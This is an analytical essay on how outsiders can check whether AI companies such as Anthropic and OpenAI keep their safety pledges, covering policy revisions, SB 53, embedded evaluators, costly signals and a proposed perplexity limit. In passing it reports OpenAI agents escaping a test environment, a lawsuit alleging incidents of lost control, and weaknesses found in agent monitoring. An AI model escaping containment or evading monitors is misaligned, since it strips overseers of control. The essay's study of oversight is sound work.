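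The LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was partly about an older description of such commitments, which included the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". One participant thought it would be strange to read into this an unspoken "unless other groups are not also delaying". On the natural reading, Anthropic promised to pause alone but kept the right to withdraw the promise. Such a promise is worth something because withdrawing it publicly is embarrassing, but it is worth less than one the company can't withdraw.

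The right to revise a pledge also lets a company avoid a recorded breach. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that fails a certain test, and it learns in May that its next model will fail. Releasing the model in June would earn it $300 million. If it releases the model under the old rule, it breaks its pledge, and an observer can conclude that its willingness is below $300 million. If it relaxes the rule in May and then releases the model, it has always complied with the rule in force at the time.

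One remedy is to judge each model by the policy in force when the company began training it. Any later relaxation that made the release possible would then count as a breach of the older promise. Companies would object that this punishes them for correcting mistakes, and sometimes they would be right, so the scorer should record the company's reason for the change next to the result.

To mark Anthropic down for version 3.0 on this basis, the scorer would have to find a model that the old text would have blocked. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". The revision therefore doesn't show a limit to what the company would have given up in February 2026. It does show that Anthropic expected that keeping the old promise would eventually require it to give up too much, or would do more harm than good.

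Counting breaches alone gives odd results here, because a strict count would include a three-day delay in testing but not the removal of the unilateral pause. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its own policy, including a set of model evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

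### The security change of May 2025

A much smaller revision looks worse because of its timing. Anthropic had promised to apply a stronger set of safeguards, the ASL-3 standard, to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It first applied the standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the standard's security requirements.

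The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the security had to stop. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. If a foreign government blackmailed an ordinary engineer into copying the model weights, the standard arguably covered the theft on 13 May and no longer covered it on 14 May. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision that amended a footnote.

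In its explanation, the company argued that the main threat from a model at this level came from large numbers of people using it without safeguards. They were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) than through theft. Only a few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so stopping them would not change the risk much.

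This may well be right, although a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. But the argument, at least as it appears in the policy's changelog, doesn't depend on anything Anthropic had just discovered, so the company could have made it months earlier.

The timing fits both an honest correction and a company weakening a standard it was about to miss. Engineers often find out what a standard demands only when they have to meet it, so even an honest company would make many of its corrections in the last few weeks. An internal assessment from early May could distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it gained almost nothing by relaxing it, and the change looks like a correction. If it didn't, the revision let it release a valuable model on schedule without breaching the standard.

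### Learning or pressure

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not "hard commitments", and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This is a sensible test for revisions, and an outsider could apply it to the rest of the policy, but would need to know what the company was able to achieve.

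The reasons a company gives are the easiest place to start. If it relaxes a rule because new tests show that a capability is less dangerous than it thought, others can examine the tests. A company that relaxes a rule because rivals are ignoring similar ones is responding to pressure, even if it has good reasons to give way. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 is mostly of the second kind, by its own account. The company also claimed to have learned that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That claim was as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise, but by 2026 the company had much more revenue to lose.

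If a company revises its safety rules because it has learned more, some of the changes should make the rules stricter. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, but added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.0 of its policy removed the pledge to pause unilaterally but introduced reports on the company's overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to approve the outside reviewers.

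Many of these changes do make the pledge stricter, but almost all of the stricter rules are about reporting and oversight, which burden the company far less than a long delay would. An observer should therefore compare the most burdensome thing each version could have forced the company to do, as well as the number of duties.

Changes of wording can matter too. The definition of a highly capable model refers to doubling the pace of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities overall, not just twice as much output from researchers. Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy. But researchers also need chips and time to run experiments, so their output could double before the pace of overall progress does. The promises that depend on this threshold would then take effect later than some readers had expected. Version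 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the threshold for critical cyberattack capability. The timing invites suspicion because the rule was about to constrain the company. But OpenAI also had fresh evidence that its safeguards didn't work, after its agents had escaped from a test environment, and it was adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. A company looking only for an easier rule would be unlikely to accept that overhead while it was short of chips. The monitoring can be an improvement even if other changes in the same revision make it easier to release a model, so it makes sense to judge each clause separately.

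### When the law requires a framework

California's SB 53 has made some of these promises legally binding. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Keeping a rule that a company has written into its framework is therefore no longer purely voluntary.

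How much this weakens the evidence depends on what a breach would cost the company. Suppose following a rule means giving up $300 million. If the only penalty for breaking it were a $1 million fine, the company would gain $299 million from a breach, so following the rule would still show a great deal of willingness. But breaching a legal duty could also bring lawsuits, worried customers and a difficult relationship with regulators. If the company expects these to cost another $250 million, following the rule shows only that it would give up at least $49 million for the sake of the pledge.

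Large companies also tend to obey clear laws without calculating whether doing so benefits them. This disposition is useful, but it differs from willingness to keep a voluntary promise because it would disappear if the law were repealed.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but after a material change the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes breaking a rule harder than rewriting it, as is already the case with voluntary pledges. It does at least require companies to give reasons that others can check.

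Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the most serious risks and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense rather than a statutory one. Where legal requirements differ, it will address them in another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's law and the European Union's rules, and overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power, and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

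This arrangement is useful because a company may want to try out a strict rule before it knows whether the rule works, and would hesitate if every failure broke the law. If all published promises became enforceable, companies would probably publish fewer and vaguer ones. But a separate document also lets a company advertise an ambitious standard while being legally answerable only for a modest one. thezvi worries that companies could also game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, and doubts that anyone could write a specification that xAI or Meta couldn't easily get around.

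When a company keeps its voluntary and binding rules in separate documents, observers can compare the two. The company remains free to break rules that appear only in the voluntary document, so following them is stronger evidence of its willingness. Observers have to repeat the comparison after each revision, because the company can move a rule from one document to the other.

### Holding back while rivals advance

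Anthropic faced a test of this kind in the same week that version 3.0 took effect. The company had barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove these two restrictions while renegotiating its contract, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the president told federal agencies to suspend use of its technology. Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and said the label would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

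On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic had kept its restrictions even though its rivals did not hold back, which is the position Alder likes least.

The billions Anthropic cited in court don't establish that it was willing to lose that much. It was arguing that the government had harmed it, and the executives who refused may have expected to lose only the contract. Fudan University treats the restrictions as part of Anthropic's branding, and they probably won it some admirers. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would have had strong reason to give in once the government began cutting it off.

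Within a few days, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development even if rivals didn't, and accepted a large loss to keep two restrictions on how customers used its models. Refusing one customer, even a very large one, doesn't let rivals get ahead in developing the technology, but a pause might.

The pretraining delay comes closer to testing that kind of sacrifice. Google released Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At the end of November, Amodei still gave January as the new date, so these releases hadn't led the company to abandon the delay.

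A rival's progress during a delay can be very informative about a company's willingness to keep its pledge, because it raises the cost of waiting after the company has decided to wait. Suppose Anthropic's executives expected in October that the delay would cost $200 million, and a strong Gemini 4 raised their estimate to $500 million in November. If they could still have started early and chose not to, we could infer that they were willing to lose at least $500 million, up from at least $200 million in October.

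It is unknown whether they could have started early, for the same reasons that the delay itself is hard to assess. A new product is also weak evidence of what a rival is doing now. Google must have pretrained Gemini 4 well before October, and OpenAI had stopped some of its training for part of the autumn. A company deciding when to begin pretraining needs to know how soon its rivals' next models will arrive. If Google and OpenAI were also between large runs, Anthropic risked less by waiting than their product launches suggest.

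Customers who compare Gemini 4 with Claude this winter will also be comparing it with models that the delay didn't affect. The delay will hurt sales mainly in 2027, if it hurts them at all.

In Anthropic's favour, its policy does not promise to delay when close rivals have weaker safeguards, and version 3.4 of July 2026 still had the appendix on competitors. Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard the company had chosen, not one its policy required. If Google was close behind or ahead, Anthropic was doing more than it had promised.

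The run's start date will add to the evidence. If Anthropic waited until January while losing customers to Google, the delay would look more like a real sacrifice. If it instead announced in December that its safeguards were ready early, an observer would want to see the tests they passed and check what Google released that month.

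## How a company can make its restraint checkable

When Anthropic's postponed training run begins, outsiders will still depend on the company for most of what they know about the delay. A company that wants people to believe its account can do something that a less willing company would not copy, which economists and political scientists call a *costly signal*. The signal works only if it requires a sacrifice that a willing company can bear and an unwilling one would find too great.

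Suppose a company gains $200 million if people believe it will keep its pledge, because regulators trust it and good engineers want to work there. It offers to let outside evaluators inspect anything and publish what they find, which will cost it $60 million in staff time and leaked secrets. A company that means to keep its pledge comes out $140 million ahead. A company that plans to break it also faces an 80% chance of exposure, which would cost it $400 million. Its expected cost is $380 million (60 + 0.8 × 400), far more than the $200 million gain, so it doesn't make the offer. (It could make the offer and then keep the pledge, but it won't if breaking the pledge is worth more than $140 million to it.) An observer who sees the offer can conclude that the company is willing to keep its pledge.

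Now suppose the company chooses the questions and which employees the evaluators may interview. Staff time and leaks cost only $20 million, and the chance of exposure falls to 10%. The willing company gains $180 million. The unwilling one also faces an expected exposure cost of $40 million, but it still expects to gain $140 million. Both types therefore invite the evaluators in, and the observer can't use the invitation to tell them apart.

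Refusing the broader offer doesn't prove bad intentions. If leaks alone would cost a company $250 million, it will refuse however willing it is.

### Paying now or risking a penalty later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways leaders can convince other governments that they mean what they say. They can *sink costs*, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

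AI companies can show restraint by making an immediate sacrifice or by publishing a promise. If Anthropic moves pretraining staff to safety work, it loses their pretraining work right away, whereas a published promise hurts it only if it breaks the promise and people notice.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied these ideas to AI and discussed two further kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time, such as the cost of letting outsiders monitor how a data centre uses its chips. Reducible costs come at the start but can be recouped later, such as the cost of making models easier to interpret. One of the report's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. The delay may well have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but it was a poor signal because outsiders learned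 of it from Anthropic afterwards and couldn't check when Claude had been ready.

A penalty deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to be caught. If being found to have broken a promise would cost it $500 million in lost trust, but outsiders have only a 10% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $50 million. Raising that chance to 80% raises the expected penalty to $400 million, even if the promise stays the same. This is the main reason to want better records of training.

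A larger penalty for breaking a pledge, like a larger legal fine, makes a company's later restraint weaker evidence of willingness. The company's decision to accept the penalty voluntarily is stronger evidence.

Even a promise backed by a large financial penalty can mislead. Suppose a company knows in October that the chips for its next training run won't arrive until January. It promises not to start before then, and puts up $500 million that it will forfeit if it does. The promise looks brave, but the company risks nothing because it couldn't start sooner anyway. A promise to wait until the company's safeguards pass certain tests would be more informative, because it might still apply when the chips arrived.

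### Records that would help

The most useful record would be a **dated plan** for the next training run, given to an outside auditor or evaluator before the company had any reason to pause. It would list the start date, the chips and data needed, and the expected finish date, and the outside party could later confirm what it said. A company that didn't trust anyone with the plan could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. When the company later released the plan, anyone could recompute the code and check that the text hadn't changed. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason, so that they can't decide what they were looking for after seeing the results.

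A company could still file an optimistic start date and present its usual delay as caution, or file several plans and reveal only the convenient one. Whoever holds the plans should count them and compare earlier ones with what happened. If a company's runs usually start five weeks late, safety may account for only one week of a six-week delay.

Outsiders have already obtained dates of this kind. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models whose training runs had finished in July, between August and September, and between September and October 2026. With runs finishing that often, Anthropic could plausibly have planned to start another in November. But the dates also fit the suggestion that the company was between runs anyway,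 and outsiders would need to see the plan for the next run to rule that out or confirm it.

**Release criteria** are easier to share, since anyone can read them. If OpenAI had published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed on each safety test, outsiders could have seen how far short of "the bar" it fell and whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared the same one. But companies can revise the criteria or leave them unfinished. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 level of safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, the new policy didn't detail the "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise had also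 covered, which were tests to show that a model was getting close. The company's version history linked to a marked-up document that showed the change, but didn't mention it in the main text.

**Compute records** would show what a company did with the chips that a pause freed. A cloud provider can usually confirm how many chips were running, but finding out what they were used for takes someone inside the company. An evaluator could check a sample of the logs. If 10% of the jobs labelled as safety work were something else, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one mislabelled job. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 39%. Those few jobs might use most of the chips, so it would be better to sample in proportion to the computing power each job used.

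A company's logs would need to cover internal use of finished models as well as training runs. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. A company could therefore leave its pretraining chips idle for six weeks while its researchers used an unreleased model to improve the next one, and records of training runs alone wouldn't show that work.

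**Reports from staff** can reveal what the records leave out. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Exaggerating a pause may be neither, so an engineer who reported it might have no protection. Employees also have to consider that OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated grounds involved inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about whom they talk to.

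**Statements to investors** carry legal risk, so the delay reported in Anthropic's prospectus is somewhat credible. But an audit covers the financial statements, not the list of risks. A company could hire its auditors to check a narrower claim, for example that 100,000 chips stood ready on 1 November and that it had paid for them. The auditors would check only that claim, so if the data for the run wasn't ready, their statement would be accurate but misleading.

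### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could examine most of these records at once. In September, Amodei said the evaluators' job is to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and called embedding them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Altman promised the same "employee-like access" on 12 September.

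The evaluators and the companies then argued about who would control the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

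A week later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR is the only organization in the highest of the company's three access tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was talking to Hugging Face about a role.

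OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets out the terms for both companies, using details from NDTV, thezvi and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to a risk assessment team's, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
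| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment is under discussion | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
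| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the company's alignment tests; a longer study planned for 2027 | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, which it helps OpenAI's researchers to debug | Some findings as the work continues |

METR's position at Anthropic is fairly close to an employee's, but the OpenAI arrangements are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. Its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches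 them.

Apollo also says it can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers will at least know that something is missing.

Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still do what Altman promised. For now, the arrangement is closer to the second offer in this section's opening example, which an unwilling company would also make.

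Observers also disagree about whether OpenAI had a choice. thezvi writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act, but the quotation it gives as evidence says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, which is itself voluntary. However, California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents of lost control, and even an unwilling company would have good reasons to invite evaluators in when facing such a suit.

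The scope of the assessments matters most for judging pauses. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will see saved versions of a model from a large reinforcement learning run, and their dates might show when the run stopped and restarted, but nobody has asked METR to check. Six METR employees were in Anthropic's building before its prospectus came out. A short statement from them that an earlier schedule had the next run starting in November, and that the chips were ready, would settle most of the argument about the delay.

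Six evaluators can't look at everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a fair objection to treating the evaluators' silence as assurance that nothing is wrong, but it applies less to a specific question about one date.

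### A shared limit on perplexity

Evaluators can check a promise only if it is specific. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI publishes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Lower is better. Perplexity is *e* to the power of that number, if the logarithms are natural. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing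 between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI keeps a fixed sample of its own code out of its models' training and tests the models on it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table shows the scores and the abilities that appeared with them, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises them. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability a model gives the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

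| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for his approach, because a limit on perplexity might cover an ability that nobody has thought to test, which a rule that restricts models once they pass a cyberattack test can't do.

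A limit would also make restraint easier to measure. The score falls gradually during pretraining, so a company could see a run approaching the limit and stop. An auditor could score saved versions of the model on fresh text. The distance from the limit would show whether the company was giving anything up to keep its promise. If the limit were 0.70, a company whose best model scored 0.80 would give up nothing by respecting it, while one that stopped at 0.70 with three months of reserved chips unused would give up a great deal.

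The obvious way to game the limit is to stop pretraining when the model reaches it and improve the model by other means. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself cautions that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had similar scores in OpenAI's published figures. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

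Companies could also manipulate the score itself, because a limit would give them a reason to want a worse one. They could train a model on less of the kind of text that the test uses, or train it to predict that text badly while keeping its other abilities. They could also change the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's prediction errors on a passage add up to 200. If the tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If another tokenizer divides it into 200 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the log-perplexity is 1.00, and the model looks much weaker. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the tokenizer problem. Using hidden test passages from many subjects, and changing them often, would help with the other two.

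Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text can't be predicted perfectly. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach that score. Small measurement errors and disagreements over which test passages to use would then matter more.

Pachocki's proposal to tie AI limits to perplexity scores isn't yet a pledge that anyone could keep or break. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date, and quotes Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

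Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can now see how its pretraining is going. But this is hard to read as a sign that OpenAI is willing to stop, because it also gains from proposing the measure that everyone else might have to use.

### Secrets, dependence and antitrust

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how redaction can weaken a good inspection. METR had data on unreleased models and interviews with staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that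 the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said that the investigation was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators.

The redactions directly affect some of the promises to delay in Anthropic's policy, which depend on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has already been crossed. But METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Outsiders can't settle the question without the redacted evidence. Anthropic has promised its own report on where it stands.

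McCandlish's reasons are good ones for hiding a training method, but much weaker for hiding whether a run was scheduled for November. An evaluator could confirm that without describing the model, the data or the algorithms, so a company that wants people to believe in its pause has little excuse for withholding that information once the run has begun.

The evaluators also depend on the companies they inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that displeases them. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, including about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to METR. It does accept free access to models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and also uses that access for its other research. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly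 considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its work. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he counts Goodfire's refusal to sell in its favour.

METR has published criticism despite its dependence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access after the May review, which is mildly encouraging, though reporting that a company had falsely claimed to have paused would be a harder test.

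Agreements between rivals can violate American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from restraining trade unreasonably. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. Under the strictest approach, the *per se* rule, an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal whatever its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court applies the *rule of reason* and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view an agreement to slow down very differently from an agreement to invest in safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

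A good safety argument may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), one of the cases the firm cites, engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. A shared perplexity limit could face the same problem, because competitors would be agreeing on how good their products may become. This is why Amodei wants the government to mediate such agreements or waive the antitrust rules.

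Antitrust law therefore gives companies a real reason not to slow down together, and an unwilling company can use it as an excuse. An observer can check whether a company that blames the law has asked for permission. The Justice Department will review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge the agreement, and a company can also lobby Congress for an exemption. Asking takes little effort, so it is only weak evidence of willingness, but a company that keeps citing the law and never asks probably doesn't mind the restriction much.

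A company can take many of the steps in this section without anyone else's agreement. It can file its training plans, open its compute records to evaluators and publish its release criteria. OpenAI could also specify a perplexity limit for its own models and say what it would do if one reached it.
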